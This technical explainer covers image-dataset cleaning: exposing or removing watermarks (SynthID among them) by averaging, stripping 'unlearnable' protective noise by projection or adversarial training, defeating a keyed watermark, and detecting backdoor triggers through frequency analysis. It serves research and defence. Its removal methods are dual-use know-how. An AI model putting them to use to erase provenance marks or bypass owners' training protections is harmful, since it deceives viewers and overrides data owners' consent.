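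Dong and colleagues explain this as shortcut learning. An encoder and its decoder train together, and they can learn one fixed pattern more easily than a pattern that depends on the picture. The networks with high scores learned to read messages after seeing relatively few images, which fits this explanation. When the researchers replaced the part of RivaGAN that adapts the mark to the picture with a fixed pattern, RivaGAN's score rose sharply. *Robust Watermarks Leak* (2025) points to a second cause. Learned watermarks become larger or stronger to survive compression, and the feature representations of different marked images then contain similar patterns.

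In 2026 a developer said that averaging had also exposed part of SynthID. According to *developer claims google synthid watermark can be copied or weakened*, the developer generated about 200 test images with Google's Gemini, and Google strongly disputes that anyone has reliably cracked the system. techyes.pages.dev's *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered* includes a black image in which a colourful pattern appears. Nearly black images suit this method because they have hardly any content to average away. If σ is 3 instead of 60, 200 images give a standard error of 0.2. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, because an encoder that adapts its mark to each picture could give 200 nearly identical black images a shared pattern that photographs don't have.

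Using several patterns makes averaging less effective. If three patterns are equally common, each enters the average at a third of its strength, so 8 grey levels become 2.7, and the result is a blend that matches none of them. Yang and colleagues mixed three Tree-Ring patterns among 5,000 images, subtracted the average from marked images, and measured how well Tree-Ring's detector still told these from clean ones. Its AUC was above 0.7, compared with below 0.2 when there was only one pattern. (An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the images looked less marked than clean ones.)

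Mixing several watermark patterns does not always prevent removal by averaging. With more than four DwtDctSvd patterns and unrelated clean photographs, subtracting the average reduced the decoder's accuracy to below 0.1. The researchers have no explanation for this result, and they regard multiple patterns as a stopgap.

More recent watermarks take averaging into account. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) includes it in its standard tests. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) writes a message by strengthening certain positions in a generator's starting noise. Because someone might find these positions by their unusual strength, it also strengthens decoy positions, using random values. It can also add a 16-bit fingerprint of the picture to the 32-bit user number, so that one user's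 images don't all have the same message.

### Finding the marked images in a mixed dataset

The methods so far start from a collection in which every image is marked. Someone cleaning a dataset usually has a mix of marked and unmarked images, and doesn't know which are marked, how many there are, or what the mark looks like. In *Finding needles in a haystack*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) assumed that 5% of images were marked. They based this on estimates that AI tools had made over 18 billion images within a year, compared with about 355 billion made by people. Google's figure of 180 billion suggests that the share is now higher, although it includes videos and covers several years.

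Pan and colleagues put a DwtDctSvd watermark on 5% of 10,000 ImageNet pictures and tested six existing detectors, all of which did barely better than chance. Two detectors of visible watermarks had AUCs of 0.508 and 0.512, two detectors of unusual images had 0.513 and 0.522, and two backdoor detectors had 0.514 and 0.518. The first four results make sense because the mark is invisible and tiny compared with the ordinary differences between photographs.

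The backdoor detectors failed because they rely on a change in a model's behaviour. Unlike a trigger, a watermark spread at random over all the labels doesn't help a classifier predict any of them, so the classifier treats a marked picture of a dog much like an unmarked one. For the same reason, the watermark would have almost no strength as a feature, as Khaddaj and colleagues define it.

Pan and colleagues' WaterMark Detector trains a network on a task for which the watermark is the only useful clue. The cleaner first needs a clean reference set, similar to the suspect set in size and in the general kind of images. In the main tests, both sets had 10,000 images. A small network f, with 1.93 million weights, gives each image a single number. Training lowers this number for reference images and raises it for suspect images, without labels to show which suspects have the mark.

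These pushes largely cancel out. The gradient of f for an image is a list that shows how the output would change with each weight. With N images in each set, the training program moves the weights against the direction

(1/N) [Σ_reference ∇f(x) − Σ_suspect, clean ∇f(x) − Σ_suspect, marked ∇f(x)]

Clean images in the suspect set look like reference images, so the terms for the two groups have nearly the same average but opposite signs. With 5% marked, the 9,500 clean suspect images cancel out against 9,500 reference images. That leaves an upward push from the 500 marked images and a downward push from the other 500 reference images. To satisfy both, the network has to respond to whatever distinguishes marked images from clean ones. The technique comes from ASSET, one of the two backdoor detectors that had just failed. Some of the same researchers built ASSET.

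In practice the cancellation is imperfect, because the reference images are different photographs. Pan and colleagues therefore use an asymmetric loss, with a different formula for each set. For suspects the loss is −f(x), which gives every image the same weight. For reference images it is a softmax loss, which concentrates on the images that still have high outputs:

τ · log Σᵢ exp(f(xᵢ)/τ)

The constant τ determines how strongly it concentrates on them. (The paper prints the formula for one image, without the sum. In that form it equals f(x) and has no such effect, so the sum over a batch is presumably what the authors meant.)

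If the loss for suspects also concentrated on difficult cases, training would focus on clean suspects. The network can't raise the numbers it assigns to them, because training on similar reference images lowers those numbers again. The test results are consistent with this explanation. The asymmetric loss reached an AUC of 0.968, compared with 0.786 for a linear loss on both sides. Replacing the linear loss for suspects with an exponential one, which does concentrate on difficult cases, reduced the AUC to 0.513.

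The last step is iterative pruning. A network that trains for long enough can memorise individual images and give both marked and clean suspects high numbers. But even an early, poor version tends to rank marked images above some of the clean ones. So after a set number of passes through the data, the program deletes the suspects with the lowest numbers, resets the network and trains again. If 5% of 10,000 suspects are marked and the first round deletes 1,000 clean ones, the marked share rises to 5.6%. It keeps rising as long as the deleted images are mostly clean.

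Pruning stops when 5% of the suspects remain, which takes 29 rounds at the standard rate of 10% per round. Pruning more per round is faster but removes marked images before the network has learned to recognise them. Pruning 1% per round took about 66 times as long as pruning 50%.

WaterMark Detector was much better than the six older detectors. The table shows its AUC on ImageNet pictures, except for the last two watermarks, which were tested on pictures generated from COCO captions. In the mixed tests, the four watermarks added to ImageNet pictures shared the 5% equally, as did the two used in generated pictures.

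| Watermark | Where the mark goes | AUC, one type present | AUC, mixed types |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSB | last binary digit of the pixel values | 0.852 | 0.732 |
| DwtDctSvd | frequency values | 0.968 | 0.898 |
| HiDDeN | pixels, through a neural encoder | 0.952 | 0.842 |
| StegaStamp | pixels, through a more robust neural encoder | 0.912 | 0.802 |
| Stable Signature | last stage of the image generator | 0.939 | 0.829 |
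| Tree-Ring | starting noise of the generator | 0.821 | 0.711 |

The detector does badly on LSB watermarks because they change a pixel by at most one grey level. At a false positive rate of 10%, it found 93.8% of the DwtDctSvd images. In a set of 10,000 images, 500 of them marked, it flagged 469 marked images and 950 clean ones.

Some of the published figures contradict each other. For StegaStamp on ImageNet, the detector reportedly finds 81.9% of marked images at a false positive rate of 10%, but 90% at a rate of 8.2%. Both can't be true, because a looser threshold never finds fewer images. The results for mixed watermarks also look strange. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate needed to find 90% of marked images is exactly 0.100 higher than with one type of watermark, a pattern that separate measurements are unlikely to produce. The principle of the method is sound, but someone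 should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

Finding a suitable reference set is also a practical problem. With suspects from ImageNet, the AUC was 0.957 when the clean images came from COCO, another varied collection of photographs, but only 0.632 with pictures of cars and 0.612 with celebrities' faces. With such narrow reference sets, the clean images no longer cancel out, and the network can meet its training objective by, for example, telling cars from everything else. Synthetic images can make up part of the reference set. Pan and colleagues used one program to caption the suspect images and another to generate new pictures from the captions. The AUC was still 0.958 when 40% of the reference set was made this way, but 0.684 at 80%.

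A watermark that is equally common in both datasets cancels out, so whoever cleans the data has to be sure the reference images are unmarked. This is getting harder with recent web images. Photographs from before 2023 can't have SynthID marks, but they may well have a photo agency's watermark.

WaterMark Detector doesn't need an identical pattern in every image. Pan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.987 for SSBA, a backdoor attack that computes a new trigger for each picture, with 10% of the images altered. Any encoder may leave traces common to its outputs, which a network can learn even though the average pattern is close to zero. But the AUC was only 0.653 for DIAGNOSIS, which slightly distorts images so that their owner can later tell whether a model trained on them.

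More recent detectors don't need a matching reference set because they learn from labelled examples of known watermarks. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of eight watermarks, if any, an image has. Anyone cleaning a dataset also needs to find watermarks that were not among the examples. *AWPD* (Ao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine types, holding out each type in turn and training a network on the other eight. Half of the test images had the unfamiliar watermark, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 98.5% of the time for HiDDeN, 89.4% for SynthID and 85.9% for Tree-Ring.

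The detector was right less than 60% of the time on LSB and Patchwork, two old methods that change pixel values directly. Accuracy also fell when Ao and colleagues left closely related watermarks out of the training examples. Such a detector is therefore convenient for the watermarks that AI companies currently use, but it may well miss one that works on a different principle. Comparing the dataset with clean images is more promising for that kind of watermark, if the person cleaning the dataset can find enough clean images of the same kind.

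## One noise pattern per class in "unlearnable" datasets

A watermark that appears regardless of label doesn't help a classifier. Owners who want to stop others from training on their images therefore add faint noise to every picture before publishing it, using a pattern tied to the picture's label, so that a network learns to recognise the noise instead of the content and then fails on ordinary pictures. Researchers call the result an unlearnable dataset. The labels stay correct and the pictures look much the same, but people may still see the noise at the usual limit of 8 grey levels, according to *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026), which uses 4 instead.

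Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, write the owner's aim as

max_δ E_test L(F_Θ(δ)(x), z), where Θ(δ) = argmin_Θ Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), zᵢ)

The part after "where" describes ordinary training on the altered images, and the part before it maximizes the trained network's loss on clean test images. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so practical methods solve an easier problem. Huang and colleagues alternate between training a network and adjusting the noise to minimize the training loss. Once the network can predict the label from the noise alone, the loss is close to zero and further training barely changes the weights.

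### Why one pattern per class works so well

Class-wise noise predicts the label perfectly because no two classes share a pattern, and nothing in the photographs themselves predicts it as well. The noise doesn't need to be carefully designed. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 class its own random noise pattern, and a ResNet-18 trained on the result classified only 10.03% of clean test images correctly, no better than guessing.

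The shortcut is also so simple that a linear classifier can learn it. For each label, a linear classifier multiplies every pixel value by its own fixed weight and adds up the products, then picks the label with the highest total. Data are linearly separable if some set of weights gets every item right. CIFAR-10's photographs are far from linearly separable. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to them, it got only 53.88% of the training images right. Fitted to class-wise noise alone, it got 100%.

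Faint noise can outweigh a photograph because it adds up over many pixels. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose the noise raises or lowers each number by 8, and the weights for its class are +1 where it raises them and −1 where it lowers them. The noise then adds 8 × 3,072, or about 24,600, to the total for that class. If the picture's values have a standard deviation of 60, as in the previous section's example, the picture typically shifts the total by only 60 × √3,072, or about 3,300.

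### Removing the noise by projection

A linear classifier that finds the noise so easily can also help to remove it. The method of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, orthogonal projection, has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the marked images. Its weights form a matrix W with 3,072 rows and a column for each of the ten classes. For class-wise noise, the columns closely resemble the patterns.
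2. Convert the columns of W into ten directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. These form the matrix Q.
3. Replace the images X by (I − QQᵀ)X, where I is the identity matrix. This measures how much of each direction an image contains and subtracts exactly that much.
4. Train the real network on what is left.

In an example with two classes and three-pixel images, pixel values are relative to mid-grey. The owner adds (3, 4, 0) to every cat image and (−3, −4, 0) to every dog image. Both patterns lie along one direction, q = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is the cat pattern divided by its length, 5.

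A cat picture with the values (5, 0, 20) becomes (8, 4, 20). Its score along q is 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 8, and a positive score means "cat". If the owner had labelled the same picture "dog", it would have become (2, −4, 20), with a score of −2, so the classifier's answer depends on the noise alone.

Projection subtracts the score times q:

(8, 4, 20) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.2, −2.4, 20)

(2, −4, 20) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.2, −2.4, 20)

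The two versions are now identical, and the unmarked picture, which scores 3, gives the same result. Removing the noise also removed any part of the picture that lay along the same direction, so the first two pixels, originally 5 and 0, are now 3.2 and −2.4.

On CIFAR-10 this loss is small, because projection removes only ten of 3,072 dimensions. Accuracy after training on clean images falls from 94.37% to 90.16%. CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, loses 100 dimensions, and clean accuracy falls from 74.14% to 26.78%. Training on projected CIFAR-100 images with class-wise random noise gives a higher accuracy, 51.23%. This is probably because a linear classifier trained on clean images learns what the classes look like, so projection removes useful content, whereas one trained on marked images learns mostly noise.

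Averaging the images of a class also reveals its pattern, but subtracting the average doesn't work. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried it on Wu and colleagues' one-pixel shortcut, accuracy stayed at 12.62%, compared with 87.94% after projection. Subtracting a different average from each class introduces another class-wise change. For example, the marked pixel has the same value throughout its class, so subtraction turns it into a constant zero, which probably identifies the class just as well. Projection avoids this problem because it treats all classes alike.

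The table shows how accurately ResNet-18 classified clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on each dataset. A later passage explains adversarial training.

| Noise in the training images | Pattern | No defence (%) | Projection (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.37 | 90.16 | 87.16 |
| Random | class-wise | 10.03 | 90.37 | 86.36 |
| Huang and colleagues | class-wise | 14.49 | 89.98 | 85.56 |
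| One-pixel shortcut | class-wise | 15.35 | 87.94 | 11.77 |
| Huang and colleagues | sample-specific | 24.56 | 65.17 | 85.64 |
| Neural tangent | sample-specific | 40.78 | 82.21 | 84.85 |
| Adversarial poisoning | sample-specific | 7.96 | 14.74 | 85.32 |
| Autoregressive | sample-specific | 13.77 | 13.03 | 84.09 |

Projection practically cancels the class-wise noise of Huang and colleagues. Accuracy reaches 89.98%, within 0.2 points of the result for clean images put through the same procedure. Projection recovers much less accuracy against their sample-specific noise. That noise is also linearly separable, even when added to the pictures, so separability alone doesn't guarantee that projection will work. Presumably the noise is spread over more than ten directions, and a network can still learn from the noise left after projection. Images with the neural tangent noise were the least separable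 of all, yet projection raised accuracy to 82.21%, which the researchers found surprising.

"Unlearnable" is also an exaggeration for some of these datasets. The researchers took networks trained on them, kept the features, and trained only a new final layer on 5,000 clean images. The best accuracy was 69.99% with adversarial poisoning, compared with 35.97% for the features of an untrained network. Accuracy was 34.09% with the class-wise noise of Huang and colleagues, so that network had learned nothing useful. Class-wise noise can protect images very well if nobody tries to remove it.

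### Autoregressive noise

Autoregressive noise is a counterexample to the leading explanation of unlearnable datasets before this work, which was that their noise is linearly separable. A linear classifier labels only 39.58% of the patterns correctly, lower than its accuracy on the photographs themselves, yet the noise reduces a network's accuracy to 13.77%.

In an autoregressive pattern, a fixed rule determines each value from the values before it. Images of one class share the rule but start from different random numbers, so their patterns differ. For example, in a two-pixel pattern, the rule for class A could make the second value the negative of the first, as in (3, −3) or (−3, 3), while the rule for class B makes the two equal, as in (3, 3) or (−3, −3). Each class averages to (0, 0), and no weighted sum of the two pixels separates the classes. But the absolute value of the pixels' sum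 is 0 for every pattern in class A and 6 for every pattern in class B.

The images share a relationship between neighbouring pixels, which someone who compares images pixel by pixel will miss. Convolutional networks are good at detecting it because they apply the same small filter all over an image. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that two layers are enough to separate the autoregressive patterns. Projection, however, has no fixed direction to remove, and the linear classifier's weights look like those for clean photographs.

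### Why adversarial training still works

Adversarial training is meant to make networks robust to small changes in their input. At every step, the training program looks for the change to each image that most increases the loss, within a limit such as 8 grey levels per value, and trains on the changed image.

This makes faint noise an unreliable guide to the label. If one class has +8 at some pixel and another has −8, changes of up to 8 can bring both to zero. The network can then lower its loss only by using features that survive these changes, such as the shape of a ship. The program doesn't have to know the pattern or find it in a second image, so sample-specific noise withstands the changes no better than class-wise noise. In the table, accuracy is between 84% and 87% for every noise that stays within a small limit. The one-pixel shortcut survives because it changes its pixel by far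 more than 8 levels.

Adversarial training takes several extra calculations per image to search for the worst change, and it lowers accuracy on clean data from 94.37% to 87.16%. The limit on the change also has to be large enough. Fu and colleagues designed a "robust" noise to withstand adversarial training. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026), a network trained on it reached 29.01% accuracy with a limit of 2 grey levels, 42.84% with 4 and 82.67% with 8. Most other noise fails at lower limits. With the noise of Huang and colleagues, accuracy was already 87.04% at a limit of 2.

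### Newer noise and the defences against it

Liu and colleagues take the linear shortcut as their starting point. Other methods use a deep network to design the noise, but theirs, Perturbation-Induced Linearization, uses only a linear classifier f. After training f on the clean images, it adjusts each image's noise δ to minimise

0.9 · CE(f(δ), z) + 0.1 · KL(f(x − δ), uniform)

The cross-entropy (CE) term is small when f can predict the label z from the noise alone. The KL term is small when f assigns every label about the same probability given x − δ, the image with the noise subtracted, which is what the owner publishes. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with about 15 hours for the robust noise.

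ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77%. Liu and colleagues then tested three kinds of defence:

- **Data augmentation** means varying the training images, for example by rotating them, removing colour or blending two together. Accuracy stayed below 20% in every case. By contrast, removing colour defeated the noise of Huang and colleagues completely (89.15%).
- **JPEG compression** discards fine detail, including some of the noise. Accuracy rose to 35.26% at a quality setting of 90 and 76.71% at 10, where clean images gave 83.90%.
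- **Adversarial training** with a limit of 8 gave 79.25%, compared with 80.59% for clean images.

The last result means that the noise had almost no effect on anyone prepared to use adversarial training. Liu and colleagues still see a practical victory for the owner because that training is so demanding. This is reasonable for a small dataset in little demand, but less so for a valuable one. They did not test orthogonal projection, which may be only partly effective here even though the noise was built for a linear classifier. The noise differs from image to image, and projection was only partly successful against the sample-specific noise of Huang and colleagues.

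Another new method, from *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), withstands both projection and adversarial training. It combines sample-specific noise with a slight colour tint shared by every image of a class. A ResNet-18 reached only 12.81% accuracy after projection and 24.96% after adversarial training. The best of seven defences, which cleans images with a diffusion model, raised accuracy to 57.49%.

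The tint accounts for much of this. In a separate comparison, adversarial training recovered 77.50% without the tint and 24.41% with it, probably because the tint is so large. The method allows a tint that typically changes pixels by about 25 grey levels (a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels), while the rest of the noise stays within 8. Adversarial training with a limit of 8 can't cancel the tint, though a viewer may not notice it without the original for comparison because it is even.

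The tint is again one pattern per class, so someone cleaning the dataset can look for it. When Wang and colleagues evened out the colours of each image and then applied JPEG compression, accuracy rose to 67.97%. This was higher than with any of the seven standard defences, but well below the roughly 80% that the same treatment achieved against older noise.

All these figures assume that the owner has marked the whole training set, but a company that copies images from the web will have mostly unmarked ones. Liu and colleagues put eight kinds of noise on half of CIFAR-10, and accuracy stayed between 88% and 91%. The marked images helped little but did no real damage. In one comparison, adding 45,000 of them helped no more than adding 5,000 clean images. However, *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adding images with its own noise to a clean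 half of the data lowered accuracy from 91.16% to 69.68%. If that holds up, marked images can harm a model that also has plenty of clean data, and anyone cleaning the data has more reason to find them.

### A keyed watermark for authorised users

Noise added to stop unauthorised training can also disrupt authorised training. In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) propose adding a watermark that only authorised users can detect. In their example, a company publishes protected dashcam images and sends approved researchers a secret key, along with a program that checks for the watermark and removes the noise.

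The key ζ is a list of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value. The owner chooses q positions in the image and shifts the value at each by a fixed amount, up where the key is +1 and down where it is −1. An authorised user multiplies each pixel value by its key entry, adds the products to get ζᵀx, and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. A separate watermark for each image would need a separate key for each, so the practical version uses one key and adds a uniform watermark, the same for every image, on top of the protective noise.

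The arithmetic is the same as for the linear shortcut. With 1,000 positions and a shift of 8, the watermark adds 8,000 to the total. With a standard deviation of 60, the picture typically shifts the total by about 3,300. The watermark's shift is therefore about 2.4 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.96. Zhu and colleagues measured 0.95 on images with Huang and colleagues' noise. With 2,000 positions they measured 0.999, and the protective noise still worked.

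They also tried reserving the q positions for the watermark and keeping the noise out of them. Detection then uses only those positions, so fewer are enough, and 500 gave an AUC of 0.993. But reserving too many leaves too little room for the noise. With 2,500 of the 3,072 positions reserved, the noise no longer protected the images, and a network trained on them reached 88.78% accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a random key is useless on average for detecting the watermark, and in their tests its AUC was close to 0.5. This rules out guessing the key, but not a statistical search. They didn't test such a search, but the previous section implies that averaging the images should expose the watermark, because it is identical in every image. With the same standard deviation of 60, a shift of 8 would stand out by about 30 standard errors over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, if the clean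 mean is known. A rough estimate of that mean might be enough, since averages of photographs are smooth and the watermark jumps up and down at random.

The recovered pattern would then work as a key. It could work better than the real key when the watermark lies on top of the noise, because it shows which positions to ignore. The protective noise might complicate the average, and an owner could divide the images among several keys to weaken each pattern. Zhu and colleagues suggest changing keys every month, but that doesn't help with images people have already downloaded.

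Finding the watermark could also weaken the protection. When the researchers masked 2,000 known watermark positions, detection fell to chance, but accuracy rose from 9.06% to 60.71%. They conclude that such removal is not a relevant threat because it destroys the poisoning along with the watermark. However, someone training on the images without permission would want to destroy the poisoning.

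## Triggers found in the frequency spectrum of an image

Averaging and projection work when many images share a pattern. A frequency detector instead checks each image separately for fine texture that photographs rarely contain, so it can flag a poisoned image even when no other image in the dataset has the same trigger.

### An image as a sum of waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, describes an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. For an image of N × N pixels with values g(x, y), the strength of each wave is

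D(k, l) = w_k · w_l · Σ_x Σ_y g(x, y) · cos[π(x + ½)k/N] · cos[π(y + ½)l/N]

Here k and l are the numbers of half-waves that fit across and down the image, and w_k and w_l are fixed scaling factors. When k = l = 0, the wave is flat and its strength gives the average brightness. Low values of k and l correspond to gradual changes, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon, and the highest values correspond to changes from one pixel to the next. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 wave strengths per colour, the same as its number of pixels, and reversing the calculation restores the image exactly.

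Most of a photograph's energy (the squares of these strengths) is in the slow waves, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and sharp edges cover little of the picture. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) cites measurements of natural images in which the average spectrum falls off with roughly the square of the frequency, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the strength.

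The effect of a trigger is easiest to see in a single row of four pixels, which is a sum of only four waves. The table shows a gentle gradient and three ways of altering it.

| Row | Pixel values | Flat | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 110, 120, 130 | 230 | −22.3 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Last pixel white | 100, 110, 120, 255 | 292.5 | −104.0 | 62.5 | −35.4 |
| Alternating noise, ±8 | 108, 102, 128, 122 | 230 | −16.2 | 0 | 13.2 |
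| Smooth change, up to 8 | 108, 113, 117, 122 | 230 | −10.2 | 0 | −1.2 |

The white pixel creates a jump that slow waves can't reproduce, so the medium and fast waves become strong. A patch with sharp edges does the same in two dimensions. The noise changes each pixel by only 8 grey levels but makes the fast wave eight times as strong, because the original row had hardly any of that wave. The smooth change also peaks at 8 grey levels, but it affects almost only the slow wave.

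A blended second image, such as Chen and colleagues' Hello Kitty cartoon, adds its spectrum at reduced strength. The cartoon's hard outlines add high frequencies to parts of the photograph that would otherwise be smooth, such as a cheek. Zeng and colleagues attribute the extra high frequencies to combining two unrelated images, which makes neighbouring pixels differ more. This is probably only part of the explanation, because blending two photographs with similar spectra would on average reduce high-frequency energy. If the second photograph had a weight of 0.2, the blend would have 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 times the high-frequency energy of either one. A soft photograph may therefore be harder to detect as a blended trigger than a cartoon.

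Zeng and colleagues averaged the spectra of thousands of images with and without eight known triggers, including patches, blends and faint computed noise. All eight triggers added strong high frequencies, even one that used an image generator to change facial expressions, because generators leave fine artifacts when they enlarge small internal images.

### A detector trained on random alterations

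Zeng and colleagues trained their detector without any real triggers. They took clean images and made altered copies, using five kinds of alteration:

- a white rectangle of random size in a random place
- a rectangle with a random colour
- random noise
- shadows of random shapes
- a faint copy of another image from the dataset

One detection method computes the discrete cosine transform (DCT) of every image and trains a small convolutional network to tell clean images from altered ones. For CIFAR-10, the training set had 100,000 images, half of them altered. The test set had 20,000 images, half of which contained a real trigger absent from the training data.

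The average detection rate, or true positive rate, was 98.5% across 20 tests: seven triggers on CIFAR-10, seven on German traffic signs, and six on photographs of celebrities. For comparison, the researchers also trained detectors directly on the pixels. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results.

| Trigger | DCT: detection rate (%) | DCT: accuracy (%) | Pixels: detection rate (%) | Pixels: accuracy (%) |
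|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets white square | 90.50 | 94.10 | 1.38 | 49.76 |
| Trojan square | 99.82 | 98.76 | 12.59 | 55.37 |
| Trojan watermark | 99.99 | 98.85 | 72.19 | 85.17 |
| Natural image as a patch | 99.61 | 98.66 | 10.24 | 54.19 |
| Hello Kitty blend | 96.30 | 97.00 | 30.90 | 64.52 |
| Faint noise, spread out | 99.99 | 98.85 | 56.46 | 77.31 |
| Noise in a few pixels | 100 | 98.86 | 0.00 | 49.08 |

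The pixel detector found an average of only 26% of the poisoned images across the seven triggers. On the celebrity photographs, its detection rates were higher, between 68% and 92%, but its accuracy was at most 62% because it also flagged about two-thirds of the clean faces. The DCT probably helps because it puts the fine texture from any trigger, wherever it is in the picture, into the same part of the spectrum, which is nearly empty in an ordinary photograph.

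The white square was the hardest trigger to detect in all three datasets, although a person would notice it at once. Photographs often contain other small bright objects with sharp edges, but rarely faint noise over the whole picture. A simple linear classifier found the spread-out noise in every CIFAR-10 image that had it, but found only 28.41% of the white squares. Linear classifiers generally worked well on images more than 160 pixels wide, because large images have many more high-frequency values.

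Half of the test images were clean, so accuracy here is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that pass. The CIFAR-10 figures therefore imply a false positive rate of about 2.3%, which is a small loss for someone cleaning a dataset. The missed images are a bigger problem. If an attacker put white squares on 3% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a detection rate of 90.5% would leave about 143 of the 1,500 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the cleaned dataset. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 still had an attack success rate of 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

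### Clean images from another source

The normal amount of fine texture varies with the source of the images. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to German traffic signs, it still found at least 96% of the images with each trigger, but its accuracy was only about 68% because it also flagged roughly 63% of the clean signs.

The researchers then tuned the detector on 100 clean signs and 100 randomly altered ones. Its accuracy rose to between 89% and 94% for six of the seven triggers, and for most of them the false positive rate fell to about 17%. But the detection rate for the blended cartoon fell from 96.18% to 45.67%. Zeng and colleagues suspect the two datasets are too different. The same procedure worked better on a set of Chinese traffic signs, where the tuned detector found 92.01% of the blended images.

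Images of similar subjects can have different frequency spectra. Before tuning, the detector trained on German signs was right only 58% to 65% of the time on Chinese signs, about the same as the detector trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

A curator might train a detector on photographs like CIFAR-10's and run it on a clean dataset of 900,000 such photographs and 100,000 traffic signs. At the rates above, it would flag about 20,700 photographs and 63,000 signs. Removing the flagged images would cut most of the signs from the dataset, even though the overall false positive rate would be only 8.4%. Screenshots, scans and drawings could also be flagged at high rates because they have many sharp edges.

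The curator can avoid this by tuning the detector and setting its threshold separately for each source. That requires some clean images from every source, although 100 may be enough. The curator also needs to test the tuned detector on several kinds of known trigger, because it can stop detecting one kind even as its false positive rate falls, as the result for the blended cartoon shows. Even a well-tuned detector will flag many harmless logos and captions, because it detects unnatural texture whether or not the texture predicts a label.

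### Smooth triggers

An attacker can avoid high frequencies by using a pattern that changes gradually across the picture, like the last row of the four-pixel example. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) tests a simple detector that needs no training examples. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, using a refined formula for the differences, and divides by the sum of the squared pixel values. The test image was a photograph of peppers with noise of up to 16 grey levels, computed to make a classifier mislabel it. The noise raised the ratio to between 1.9 and 5 times its original value, while a smooth wave with the same peak strength changed it by less than 1%. The noise was designed to fool an already trained classifier, not to poison training data, and one photograph is not enough to measure false positives. But the result for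 the smooth wave shows how a detector of fine texture can miss a pattern regardless of its strength.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether smooth patterns also work as triggers. Blurred versions of ordinary patterns succeeded only 75.54% of the time on average and clearly reduced accuracy on clean images. A smooth pattern designed as a trigger succeeded 97.25% of the time on CIFAR-10 when 10% of the training images were poisoned, and it reduced accuracy on clean images by only about one point. On the German traffic signs, such a trigger reduced the original detector's detection rate to 55.31%.

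Retraining improved the detector, but how much depended on the training examples. After training on images with one blurred pattern, it recognised that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but failed on other blurred patterns and on the designed trigger. After training on the designed trigger instead, it recognised that trigger with 82.49% accuracy and also found an average of 89.37% of images with blurred patterns it had not seen. In the detector's output, the designed trigger was closer to clean images than any of the blurred patterns were, so a boundary that separated it from clean images also separated the blurred patterns from them.

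These results probably overstate how well a retrained detector would do against a real attacker. The detector had seen the designed trigger during training, and the unfamiliar patterns it was tested on were all weaker attacks. Zeng and colleagues did not report testing it on a second designed trigger that it had not seen.

The detector also appears less useful for cleaning a dataset than for protecting a model in use. When the retrained detector rejected suspicious images shown to the CIFAR-10 model, the attack success rate fell from 97.25% to 19.72%. Using the detector to clean the training set as well reduced it only to 18.03%. On the traffic signs, adding this step lowered the rate from 13.27% to 13.03%. Apparently enough poisoned images remained in the training data to plant the backdoor, and nearly all the protection came from rejecting images once the model was in use.

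In *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024), Qiao, Liu and colleagues tested a trigger that slightly changes a few of an image's low-frequency components. It had a 99.88% success rate on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. The average spectrum of 10,000 images with the trigger looked like that of clean images. The researchers take this as evidence that frequency inspection can't detect the trigger, but comparing spectra by eye is a weaker test than running a trained detector.

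The smooth trigger is also a uniform watermark, since it changes the same waves in the same way in every poisoned image. Averaging enough images should therefore expose it, even if a detector that examines images one at a time misses it. This would take more images than exposing an equally strong pattern in the fast waves, because slow waves vary much more from one photograph to the next. Qiao and colleagues did not test averaging.

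### Compression and newer tests

Someone cleaning a dataset could remove fine texture from every image instead of trying to detect it. JPEG compression already removes some of it. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed poisoned CIFAR-10 images with JPEG 2000, a related format, before training on them. FTrojan, an attack that changes medium and fast waves, had a success rate of only 12.35%, compared with 99.82% in Qiao and colleagues' tests without compression. A trigger based on slight warping, described in a later section, still had a success rate of 75.09%.

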